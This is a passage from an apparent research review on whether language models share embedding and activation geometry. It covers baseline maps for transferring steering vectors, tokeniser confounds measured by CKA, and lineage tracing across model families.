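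The baseline map is important for steering because a map fitted on token vectors alone can often transfer steering vectors well. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits a least-squares map using only the output vectors of tokens. In most cases, steering vectors mapped from the 1B and 3B Llama 3 models to the 8B model had effects similar to those of the 8B model's own steering vectors. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) describes the same method with 100,000 sampled tokens. If a map fitted on middle-layer activations, like the maps of Chen and colleagues, doesn't transfer steering vectors better than this baseline, its success gives no additional evidence that the middle layers share a shape.

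Another option is to remove word identity before fitting the map. Ait Hou and Hwa took the differences between 62 words and their synonyms and found the main directions among them. Removing 20 directions reduced the gap between same-word and same-meaning similarity by 37% to 51%, and removing 50 reversed it. Since 62 differences span at most 62 dimensions, 50 directions cover most of what distinguishes those words from their synonyms. A fair test would use words that were not used to find the directions.

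It is hard to isolate the effect of tokenisers by comparing model pairs that share one with pairs that don't, because related models usually share training methods and data as well. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) compares the starting vectors of 7,460 first names that are single tokens in every model. CKA averaged 0.694 within model families and 0.544 between them. No name was split, so splitting can't explain the gap, but differences in tokeniser design, architecture and training data all could.

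*TokenPrint* (2026) is a method for tracing which models descend from which. Among 16 Qwen models with the same core vocabulary, its similarity score ranked pairs from the same lineage above other pairs 73% of the time, so a shared tokeniser doesn't account for all the similarity between related models. The reverse test, on related models with different tokenisers, is missing because publicly available relatives almost always share one.

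Comparing only the tokens that all models share also becomes impractical as the models get more varied. In *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* (2026), adding one model with a non-Latin vocabulary cut the number of shared tokens from 3,471 to 152.

Existing results could still give a first estimate of how much worse maps do when the tokenisers differ. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) fitted maps between 42 ordered pairs of models, pairing activations at the last token of each prompt. Twelve pairs are within the Llama or Qwen family and 30 are between families. They group their main results by model size, but the individual pairs could be regrouped by tokeniser. Separating the tokeniser's effect from other differences between families would still require models like TokSuite's, preferably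 trained from independent starting points.
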